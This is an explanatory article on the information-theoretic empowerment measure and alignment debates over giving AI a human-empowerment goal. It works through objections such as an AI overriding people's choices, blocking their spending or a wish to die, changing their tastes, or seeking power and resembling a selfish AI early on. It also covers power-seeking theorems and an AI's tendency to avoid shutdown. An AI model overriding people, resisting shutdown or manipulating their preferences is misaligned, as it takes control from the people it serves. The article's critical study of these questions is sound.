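# How AI alignment writers have received Daniel Polani's empowerment idea

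## What empowerment measures and how it entered alignment debate

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can affect its later observations or the later state of the world. An agent has high empowerment when it can reliably bring about many different outcomes, and none when its actions make no difference that it can perceive. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as a possible explanation of what moves animals to act when they have no particular task.

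Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, took up the measure about a decade later. Some propose a human empowerment objective, which gives an AI the goal of raising the empowerment of one or more people rather than its own. The main alternative is value learning, in which the AI infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback. Most of the argument concerns a version of the empowerment proposal that Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published in 2022. His version goes well beyond what Polani and his co-authors had claimed.

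### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Suppose a person tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, and a lamp in another room then turns red or green. If each button always produces its own colour, someone watching the lamp learns which button the person pressed, which is one bit of information, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The watcher learns nothing if the colour is unrelated to the button. Mutual information measures this in general, as the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, the mutual information between button and colour is about 0.53 bits.

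Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the wiring. A person who always presses the left button sends no information, because the watcher already knows which button will be pressed. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the buttons can produce, so it depends only on the wiring.

Empowerment is the same calculation with an agent's actions as the signal and its own future as the receiving end. Let A be a run of n actions and S the reading of the agent's sensors after the last of them. The way the world works fixes p(s|a), the probability of reading s after the run of actions a. The mutual information is

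I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

where the sum covers every a and s, and p(s) is the overall probability of the reading s. Empowerment is the maximum of this over all the ways of choosing actions:

E = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(a)

The number n is the planning horizon, or how far ahead the calculation extends. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states, and can tell them apart, has one bit of empowerment.

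The distribution p(a) that yields the maximum is used only to score a situation. An agent that maximises its empowerment scores the states it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest score, rather than choosing actions at random according to p(a). Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with a cliff. The agent may prefer to stand at the top because it could jump from there, yet never jump. If its footing is unreliable, it will stay slightly back from the edge.

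In the 2005 formula, the channel ends at the agent's sensors, while many later authors end it at the state of the world. The choice affects the result. Klyubin and colleagues computed the five-step empowerment of an agent on an unbounded grid with a box it could push. When the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although the agent could do the same things in both cases. Whoever specifies the sensor therefore decides which differences in the world count toward empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes that decision in the definition, as a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent is to control.

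### A worked example on a grid

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, that when every action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent on a square grid can stay put or step to one of the four neighbouring cells, and senses its own position. A step into a wall leaves it where it was. Over two steps it has 25 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell (left then right has the same result as staying put twice), and only the distinct cells count towards its empowerment.

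| Starting position | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |
| At the closed end of a corridor | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze and got values between 1.58 and 3.70 bits. With a horizon of ten steps, the cells with the highest empowerment were roughly those closest on average to the rest of the maze. An agent that moves towards cells with higher empowerment leaves the dead ends and settles at the junctions.

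The sum counts all 13 cells equally, regardless of which one the agent wants. Even if the agent's food lies at the end of the corridor, the open floor still scores 2.1 bits higher. Salge, Glackin and Polani write that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state unless that state happens to be highly empowered.

### Empowerment, optionality and getting what one wants

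Forum posts often use "empowerment" to mean optionality, the looser idea of having many future options open. The 2005 papers encourage this usage by summarising their principle as "keep your options open". The two ideas coincide in the grid example, apart from the logarithm, but they differ when outcomes are uncertain or the agent doesn't perceive them. A person facing ten doors, each of which leads to a room picked at random, has ten options in the everyday sense but zero bits of empowerment, because the choice of door doesn't affect which room comes next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, point out that a neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but on their definition this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result.

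The distinction between empowerment and optionality is even less clear in experiments, because calculating channel capacity takes a lot of computation. The 2020 lunar lander study that Polani co-authored instead used the diversity of reachable final states, which is closer to a measure of optionality.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment also differs from the ability to get what one wants. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot controls what the person's actions do. Under one setting of the robot, the person can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on the goals, but every route to a goal is blocked. Each step has eight possibilities (flipping one of the seven switches, or no change),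 so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. Under the other setting, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reach any, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the first setting, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal. Adding more useless switches widens the gap in empowerment between the two settings without limit.

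These figures count whole histories, whereas the 2005 formula counts only final states. Using the 2005 formula does not fix the measure, because the ranking stays the same. Three flips can produce 64 different arrangements of the seven switches (6 bits), compared with five possible final states when the goals are open (2.32 bits).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this case to make the two quantities diverge, so it is little evidence of how often they would do so in practice. To investigate that, they also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and compared empowerment with a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58. However, real settings contain many useless switches that an empowerment-maximising robot could favour, and these environments had none, because every outcome in them was a possible goal.

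### What Polani and his colleagues claimed

The 2005 papers are about evolution. An animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake, and Klyubin and colleagues thought that death alone gives natural selection too little feedback to shape a response to every situation. Their central hypothesis was that a "local and universal utility function" helps individuals survive and speeds up evolution by giving them something to improve before it is clear whether they will survive. "Local" means that an animal can work with what it has at hand, without knowledge of the whole world. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person are each a special case of having more potential for control.

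They did not equate empowerment with usefulness. In one of their examples, an animal with eyes lives in total darkness. If sensors take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment favours losing the eyes. But if the animal can also produce a flash of light, it favours keeping both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash does the animal any good. Their experiments were modest. In one, simulated evolution designed sensors for an agent near a signal source. The best sensors tracked the agent's displacement from the source when it was close, but only the direction of that displacement when it was far away.

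By 2013 the programme had produced several hypotheses. One was that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goals. Others were that adaptation raises organisms' empowerment over time and that empowerment gives artificial agents a motivation useful for many tasks. Salge, Glackin and Polani wrote that the research so far did not conclusively support any of them.

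All of this work concerned an agent's own empowerment, but the 2017 paper by Salge and Polani applied the measure to other people. It started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Robots of the time could not interpret a word such as "harm", and even lawyers dispute its meaning. Salge and Polani therefore looked for quantities that a robot could calculate without understanding language, and proposed combining three of them.

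Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the person's own senses. The robot chooses actions that keep this capacity high, which is meant to protect the person and stop the robot from getting in the way. In one simulation, a laser barrier across a room stops the person but not the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past, and falls when the robot stands so close that it blocks the person's path.

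Robot empowerment measures how much a robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect. It is meant to make the robot protect itself, since a broken robot has no empowerment. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it came too close to the person. The robot's empowerment vanished there, so a robot guided by this term alone would have an awkward tendency to keep its distance from people.

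The remaining term, human-to-robot transfer empowerment, measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses. It stands in for obedience by rewarding the robot for staying where the person can influence it and for responding consistently, so that the person can learn to direct it by gestures. In the shutdown simulation, it was highest in a ring around the person, at the distance where the person could turn the robot off by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment began to drop there. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable is limited, so when one party gains control, the other loses some.

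Salge and Polani left the weighting of the terms open. A strict order of priority would not work, because a robot can nearly always find some tiny improvement in human empowerment and would never get to the other two terms. A weighted sum avoids this but requires choosing the weights. They conjectured that the problem might disappear with a long enough planning horizon, since a robot that looked far ahead would preserve itself and stay responsive because both serve the person's future empowerment. This conjecture, which no experiment supports, is the closest the paper comes to making human empowerment a machine's only goal.

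The paper also lists serious limits. The robot must recognise a person and model what that person can do and perceive. The time horizon is a free parameter, and a short one works much better for preventing falls and collisions than for cases where people accept a restriction now for a later benefit, as with environmental laws. Salge and Polani said explicitly that they were not offering a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots, and they treated safety and compliance as secondary to whatever job the robot had. Polani was similarly measured in *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), a news report on the work, where he said that several aims of Asimov's laws "might be addressable in the context of empowerment".

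### From limiting an AI's influence to raising people's

By then, empowerment had already appeared in the AI safety literature as something to penalize rather than reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, discusses how to keep a machine from doing incidental damage while it carries out a task. In one example, a cleaning robot would ideally not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. One way to discourage this is to subtract the robot's own empowerment from its reward, so that it avoids positions of great potential influence.

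Amodei and colleagues concluded that the idea would not quite work as it stood, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how large its effects are. An agent with a button that can cut the power to a million houses can only press it or not, so the button gives it at most one bit of empowerment, less than the seven idle switches described above. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum because the later state of the world contains a full record of its actions, though it may have changed nothing important. They also noticed that penalizing an agent's influence could create a perverse incentive, since the agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

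The vase problem comes from penalising empowerment, but bits are also miscounted when empowerment is rewarded. An AI with the goal of raising a person's empowerment could add many bits by keeping a detailed log of the person's movements, without making the person more powerful in any ordinary sense.

Other safety researchers returned to the idea over the next few years, mostly to find further faults. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, repeats the suggestion of an empowerment penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) finds that an agent maximising its own empowerment would avoid irreversible damage but would have a reason to interfere with events around it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that the measure can jump when the horizon, which is chosen arbitrarily, changes. On a grid, for instance,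 a door four steps away adds nothing to a three-step calculation, and the rooms behind it count only at longer horizons.

For some years, research on empowerment and research on AI safety proceeded in parallel. Quanta Magazine (2017) contrasted Salge and Polani's "bottom-up path" with attempts to define ethical behaviour for machines from above, and named OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, among the groups for which machine ethics had become pressing. Alignment writers began to dispute the proposal to raise human empowerment in 2022, when Cannell argued that a safe AI need not learn human values in detail and could empower people instead. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* replied with points of agreement and disagreement with Cannell's wider views on AI safety. Polani does not appear to have answered Cannell or this reply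 in print.

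## The argument for empowering people instead of learning their values

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in October 2022. The essay takes its measure of empowerment and its view of evolution from Polani and his co-authors, but the argument for giving AI the objective of empowering humans is Cannell's own.

### From selfish AI to altruistic AI

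The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Someone who wants to write symphonies and someone who wants to cure malaria both do better with health, money and time. AI safety writers usually treat this as a danger, because it gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to gather power for itself. Cannell also sees an opportunity in it, because if power serves nearly every goal, an AI could help people with nearly any values by giving them more power.

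This requires an AI that can estimate power. Cannell points to simulated agents that learned to use keys, escape predators and walk, guided by little more than an approximation of their own empowerment. He accepts that nobody can compute the exact quantity over long horizons, and that the formula gives absurd answers when taken literally. For example, some string of characters would give anyone who typed it into a computer today billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity covers every string a person could type, so it counts that fortune as already theirs, even though they have no feasible way to find the string. A usable estimate would have to leave out such actions. Cannell expects developers to solve this problem in any case, since a powerful AI will need a realistic estimate of its own power.

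The AI must also have a model of other agents. Cannell thinks that any highly intelligent system will learn to predict its own future states and will reuse much of that ability to predict other people, as humans do when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. A selfish AI would predict the future, find itself in the prediction, estimate how much power it has there, and choose the actions that raise the estimate. An altruistic AI would do the same, but would find people in the prediction and estimate their power instead.

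Cannell sets this out as a claim that at least one of four statements must be true:

- Goals do not converge on power in realistic environments.
- An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful to an advanced AI.
- Advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- Altruistic AI differs from selfish AI only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell considers it implausible that convergence fails, that the drive is useless or that the models never form, so he accepts the remaining statement, about altruistic and selfish AI. A commenter objected that all four statements could be false and that nothing in the essay shows that one must be true. The commenter is right about the logic, because even if power helped nearly every agent and an AI could model people very well, an altruistic design could still need much more than a change of target. For instance, an AI has direct access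 to its own actions, but it must work out from observation what counts as a person's action and what else that person could have done. Cannell's sketch of the two designs makes their similarity plausible, but the list of alternatives adds no support.

Even if the designs are that similar, Cannell concludes only that alignment may be easier than many people expect. He also acknowledges that an AI that wants to empower people will at first want power for itself as a means of doing so, and that what it says and does early on will look much like the behavior of a selfish AI. He suggests telling the two apart by examining their internals, or by running them in closed simulations where their plans would diverge sooner.

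### Avoiding the need to specify values

The proposal's appeal depends on how hard it is to learn people's values. Those values are complex, they change, and people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to them. Cannell puts most weight on change. He expects people eventually to become "posthuman", with minds that run on computers, and thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change along the way. An AI that fixed today's version of those values in place could do lasting harm, and small errors in its model of them would grow.

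In the comments below the essay, Cannell restates this as a point about uncertainty. We know so little about what people will want in the distant future, he argues, that we must spread our guesses widely, and the best plan is then to increase people's power. A grandparent who puts money in trust for a newborn reasons similarly, since the money will help whether the child wants to study medicine or open a bakery.

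This is a good argument for raising a person's average ability to get whatever they turn out to want. But channel capacity is only a stand-in for that ability, and the example of the seven idle switches showed how much the two can differ.

A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar proposal out of concern about paternalism. An AI that serves people's well-being, or what they would want if they were better informed, has to decide when it knows better than they do. If the AI is powerful enough, its decisions may become permanent, an outcome called value lock-in. Inferring goals from behaviour still requires judgement, since someone who shows a new colleague where the office keeps its spare coffee may not want any coffee. The essay therefore proposes to "un-ask" the question of what people value and have the AI widen the range of outcomes they can reach, without taking a position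 on which outcomes are good. It adds that an AI's search for power would be less worrying if the AI handed that power to people.

The author doubts that complete neutrality is possible, since protecting meaningful choices requires some view of which choices are meaningful. If an AI cuts a person's apple into eighths, the person has more things to pick up but can no longer have a whole apple. Whether the AI has empowered them depends on how its designer chose to describe the outcomes, and that choice involves a judgement about values.

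Beliefs cause another difficulty. Telling someone in a locked room that a lever opens the door gives them a new option, but if the AI measures power by what the person believes, a lie about the lever counts as much as the truth. The 2005 formula avoids this by using how the world actually responds to actions, although an AI that follows it may then disagree with people about how much power they have. The essay suggests that a long relationship would discourage lying, since a helper whom nobody trusts can no longer empower anyone by telling them things.

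The essay leaves open whose empowerment an AI should raise when people are in conflict, how much weight animals or digital minds should get, and whether a developer would have any incentive to choose this goal over its own interests. It also leaves open how to combine the approach with inferring people's goals. A fixed weighting between the two could itself become locked in, or an AI could exploit it.

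### How far power and values coincide

In the comments Cannell offers a formula for the convergence premise. Let wₜ be the state of the world at time t, V(wₜ) the value a person places on that state, and P(wₜ) the power the person has in it. The discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much less a benefit counts for each step it lies in the future. The planning procedure f returns the best course of action for a given sum. The claim is that

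lim(β→1) f( Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ βᵗ V(wₜ) )

Cannell says that for "a wide class of value functions", the more patient a person is, the more closely the plan that gives them the most power resembles the plan that best serves their values. He adds that the discount factors this requires seem to overlap with those of real people.

The condition is demanding. With a yearly factor β, the weights on successive years are 1, β, β² and so on, which sum to 1/(1−β). The weights from year ten onwards sum to β¹⁰/(1−β), so their share of the total is β¹⁰, which is 35% when β is 0.9 and 90% when β is 0.99.

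Suppose a person can either take a long holiday, worth 10 units to them now, or spend the money on a course that leads to better work, worth 1 unit a year starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the course is worth 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9 units, so the holiday is better for them. At 0.99, the course is worth 99 units. An AI that considered only the person's long-run power would favour the course in both cases.

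The sum also extends over an infinite future, but Cannell recognises that death ends a person's empowerment and limits how far ahead it makes sense for them to plan. He answers that a well-aligned AI would work to remove that limit, for instance by transferring minds to computers. The formula therefore suits the people he expects in the future better than it suits people now. He also concedes that it fails for some values, such as those of a person who wants to die.

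The word "almost" in the essay's title reflects a further concession. An AI that cared only about empowerment would always prefer saving money to buying an expensive meal, so Cannell would use a learned model of human values for short-term wants and empowerment for the long term. He thinks the short-term values are much easier to learn. Another commenter replied that it is hard to say where the short term ends. If the boundary comes too early, the AI's idea of power is short-sighted, and if it comes too late, the AI never wants people to spend anything. For a person who discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, about 65% of the total weight falls within the next ten years, so the learned model might have to cover most of what that person values.

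Cannell attributes the formula to "convergence to empowerment theorems" and does not derive it. The best-known results of this kind come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, which are models where an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The symmetry required is that one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything another branch offers, apart from the labels on the states. "Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

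They measure power in reward instead of bits. In the version that Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts at s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The result is close to what the grandparent has in mind, the average success of someone whose wants are still unknown.

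However, the theorem does not imply Cannell's formula. Suppose an assistant can open only one of two doors for a person. The left door leads to a single permanent outcome, and the right door lets the person choose one of three other permanent outcomes. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the person's favourite is behind the right door three times out of four, so an assistant that knows nothing about the person should open that door. But one person in four wanted the outcome on the left, and patience does not help them because the result is permanent.

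The theorem supports the three-in-four claim, but Cannell needs the stronger claim that, for a particular person, the plan for gaining power and the plan for satisfying their values converge as the discount factor rises. The main result of Turner and colleagues holds at every discount factor from 0 up to 1, so it doesn't depend on patience. They address patience in a separate result about agents that maximise their average reward over time, most of which steer towards larger sets of final states.

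David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises these theorems for a different purpose. He is challenging the argument that AI systems will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity. He separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

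Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Cannell's proposal, which requires only that power be useful to people, not that they would seek it ruthlessly. But Thorstad's objection to counting over shuffled rewards does apply. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would rank another act above helping, but that doesn't show what a decent person is likely to do. People's values aren't random either, so a plan that suits most conceivable values may suit few of the values people actually hold.

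The count also depends on how one divides up the states. In what Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem, designers replace an AI's single shutdown state with a large network of states that it can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A sensible agent would notice that the states are all much alike, but then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. Trivial variations could likewise inflate a count of people's options, as the idle switches did.

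Cannell remarks that convergence turning out to be false would be good news for another reason, presumably that AI systems would then have less cause to seek power. It would also remove the main reason for giving them a human empowerment objective.

Progress in language models has also weakened the case by making human values look easier to learn. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. Thorstad infers that developers may not have to write values down as simple, brittle instructions. A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would behave over a long task, and it doesn't address Cannell's concern that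 values will change. But it makes the difficulty of describing present values a weaker reason to avoid value learning than it seemed in 2022.

### An early experiment

After having the idea, Cannell found that other researchers had already tested a version of it. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an artificial assistant to help another agent, the leader, without telling it what the leader wanted. They rewarded the assistant for increasing the leader's choice, measured in the simplest version as the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps. In environments without randomness, this measure ranks situations in the same order as empowerment does.

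In one task on a small grid, the assistant learned to open a door for the leader. In another, the leader's reward lay at the closed end of a tunnel, and the assistant had to keep out of the way. The planning horizons in these tasks were 1, 3 and 12 steps. The assistant let the leader through to the reward when the horizon was long enough, but at short horizons it blocked the leader from entering the tunnel.

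An assistant that counts the cells the leader can reach in a few steps tries to keep the leader out of a tunnel, because the tunnel scores as badly as the corridor in the earlier grid example. Over a longer period, the leader can go in and come back, so the tunnel only adds to the places the leader can reach.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used a foraging game and a game of tag in which the assistant had to protect the leader from pursuers. Across their environments, assistants that maximised the leader's choice performed about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better, as in the game of tag. Cannell suggests they did better there because the measure of choice gave the assistant more frequent feedback. Tags happen occasionally, whereas the number of places the leader can reach changes with almost every move.

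These results show that an assistant can be useful without knowing the leader's goal, at least in small simulated worlds. They are weaker evidence that an AI could look after people this way. Twelve steps is a long time in a small maze, and the assistant stopped making its mistake once it could look past the end of the leader's detour. But a person who enters a monastery or has a child may never regain the range of options they had before, so looking further ahead would not correct an AI that tried to stop them.

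### Whether anyone could build it

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, replied in the essay's comments. He doubted that an AI that maximised human empowerment would be good for people, and he questioned whether developers could produce one.

One of Byrnes's doubts was about the concept of empowerment itself. He said he has a concept of it but does not know how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An AI would learn the concept from everyday examples of people helping one another, which do not show how to extend it to a very strange future. He thought it would be safer for people to write down the formula themselves, give it a new name, and train the AI on many worked examples.

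Cannell answered that he meant empowerment as a basic objective built into the AI, not a concept it would learn. A bacterium similarly swims towards sugar without any idea of why sugar is useful. This deals with the vagueness of the everyday word and is fairly close to what Byrnes recommended. But even with an exact formula, someone must specify what the turtle can do and which differences in its future count, and that is most of what makes the question about the turtle hard. Cannell himself says that the AI would have to calculate empowerment from its learned model of the world, and he calls connecting the objective to the right parts of that model a fundamental problem.

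His best guess at a solution is what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Developers would build in a crude signal that tends to accompany the thing they want the AI to care about, and training would use the signal to find that thing in the AI's model of the world. Byrnes asked exactly which signal they would use. He gave the example of someone who feels distress when they learn that another person is helpless. Helping relieves the distress, but so does avoiding the thought of that person or no longer seeing them as someone who matters. A training signal based on this distress could reward any of these responses.

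Cannell replied that a selfish AI faces the same problem, since its objective also has to refer to something in a learned model. That is true of an AI deliberately designed to empower itself. But if instrumental convergence is as strong as he believes, an AI with almost any long-term goal will seek power for itself without being designed to, whereas concern for people's power has to come from its training.

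## Objections that empowerment misses what people want

The commenters who criticised Cannell's proposal mostly accepted that power is useful. They objected that people want power for the sake of other things, and that an AI that optimises only for people's power may keep them from getting those things.

### Using power reduces it

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner argued that an AI whose only goal is for people to be powerful would oppose their using that power for anything. For example, someone who spends their savings on a wedding or a year off work gets something they wanted but has less power afterwards.

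Byrnes made the objection more precise in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (November 2022). He distinguishes humanity's terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake (friendship, beauty, fun), from the power it would gather to get them. He argues that an AI with a human empowerment objective would help people gather power but oppose them when they "cash in" that power for what they value, and would prefer that they not want to cash it in at all.

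Byrnes explains in a footnote how an AI could want people to have power and also want to stop them using it. The AI wants people to have power later, but having power now includes being able to give up later power, for instance by spending money instead of hoarding it. An AI that always looks to later has the same reason to prevent the spending every year, so the time when it would let people spend the money never comes.

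Suppose a person has 100 units of savings that grow by 5% a year, and an AI scores plans by the discounted sum of the person's savings in all future years. If the person spends 10 units on a party today, their savings will be a tenth lower in every later year. The party lowers the score whatever the discount rate is, because it doesn't raise savings in any year. Cannell suggested to Byrnes that developers could match the AI's discount rate to the person's own, so that it would trade some long-term wealth for short-term wealth. But changing the discount rate only changes how the AI compares power at different dates, so it can't make the AI approve of a purchase that brings no power at any date.

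Cannell replies more directly by fixing a handover date. He imagines that by 2048 people can move their minds onto computers, and that developers have given the AI the goal of maximising human empowerment in that year. The AI's goal would not depend on how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that an AI with this stable goal would not have the specific problem he had raised.

His concession is narrow. Until 2048 the AI would still oppose any spending that left people with less in 2048, and people who died before then would never get to spend freely. The AI would also have no reason to look after the world beyond the planning horizon it used to measure empowerment in 2048. Cannell treats the single date as a simple case of a continuous schedule, in which the AI learns people's discount rate and their short-term wants.

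In that version, the AI has to use its learned model of people's wants to judge when a party is worth the money. Byrnes suspects that if the model were good enough, the empowerment part would become unnecessary or even harmful, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would already give them power to help them do so. Cannell would keep the empowerment part for the distant future, where he expects errors in the model to grow. He may be right about the errors, but the objection still defeats an AI that pursues empowerment alone. A mixed design avoids the objection only to the extent that its model of people's values is right about when other things should take priority over power.

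### People choose to give up options

Another commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences, even when this leaves them with fewer options. A tourist on a deep-sea submarine can do very little until it surfaces. An environmental protester who lets others tie them to a tree gives up nearly all freedom of movement, and the protest depends on that.

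Cannell replied that most apparent losses of power are exchanges of one kind of power for another. The tourist trades money for knowledge and a good story, which will help them socially. He accepted some real exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone. His reply works better for the tourist than for the protester, who may gain standing among other activists but was trying to save the tree. An AI that allowed the protest because it raised the protester's standing would try to prevent the next one if it expected nobody to notice it.

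JenniferRM, also commenting on the essay, raised the most serious case, that of a person who no longer consents to go on living after centuries of full life. Cannell agreed that an AI devoted solely to empowering this person would never want them to give up, but said they might by then be too powerful for its wishes to matter. JenniferRM answered that a design has failed if people must overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something they might validly want. The same AI would also resist much smaller reductions in the person's power.

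Cannell later argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because the wish to die comes from suffering and nearly everyone would prefer relief if they could have it. That is a good reason for an AI to offer relief, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when someone has considered the offer and refused. JenniferRM proposed a rule of consent, under which the AI would suggest ways for people to empower themselves and act only with their permission.

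*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which Polani co-authored two years before Cannell's essay, provides some experimental evidence on this objection. It tested whether an assistant could help people without working out their goals. The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game that most people find very hard, in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An artificial copilot shared the controls and could replace a player's command when it rated that command much worse than the best one available. The copilot received a reward for landing at the right site, but it could not see where the site was, and its only clue was the player's last 20 commands.

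One version of the copilot also received a bonus for human empowerment. Instead of calculating channel capacity, Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a rough measure of empowerment. Random disturbances also increase this variance, so a high score can reflect chance rather than control. The researchers acknowledge that the measure assumes similar noise everywhere.

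Twenty people each played 50 rounds with the ordinary copilot and 50 with the empowerment copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot. On a seven-point scale, they rated the empowerment copilot 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, against 5.55 for the ordinary one. They also tended to feel more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters.

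A simpler experiment compared empowerment with inferring the person's goal, which is a basic form of value learning. Four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant chose between two possible goals and one was right, inference always succeeded, in an average of 2.57 steps. When neither was right, inference succeeded only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, in an average of 4.8 steps. This supports Cannell's view that a wrong guess about what someone wants can be worse than no guess, at least where the person is trapped and almost any new option helps.

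The critic who raised the cases of the submarine and the protester also pointed out that when Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover in the air. A lander high above the ground can reach many more places than one that has landed, so the copilot protected the player's options by preventing the landing the player wanted.

Cannell attributed this to tuning, saying that nearly every machine learning system fails under some settings and that this one worked under others. He also thought the game was too short for power and goals to converge. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal, and the crew had years of work to do after landing, he argued, landing safely would keep the most options open. The critic replied that the result shows human empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization", since more of it can be worse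 for the person.

Cannell is probably right about the longer game, but in his version landing opens up more options than it closes, which would not help a pilot who wanted to land somewhere and stay for good. His point about tuning is weaker. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001 because it performed best at a task whose goal they already knew. Nobody could tune an AI that way for the choices of a whole life without first knowing what the person wanted. Du and colleagues themselves recommend inferring people's goals where that can be done accurately, and propose combining goal inference with empowerment.

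### The AI could change the person

A person's wants do not affect their empowerment at a given moment, but they do affect how much power the person will have later. For example, someone who loves parties will have less money next year than someone who loves saving. An AI that looks ahead could therefore raise its score by changing the person's tastes.

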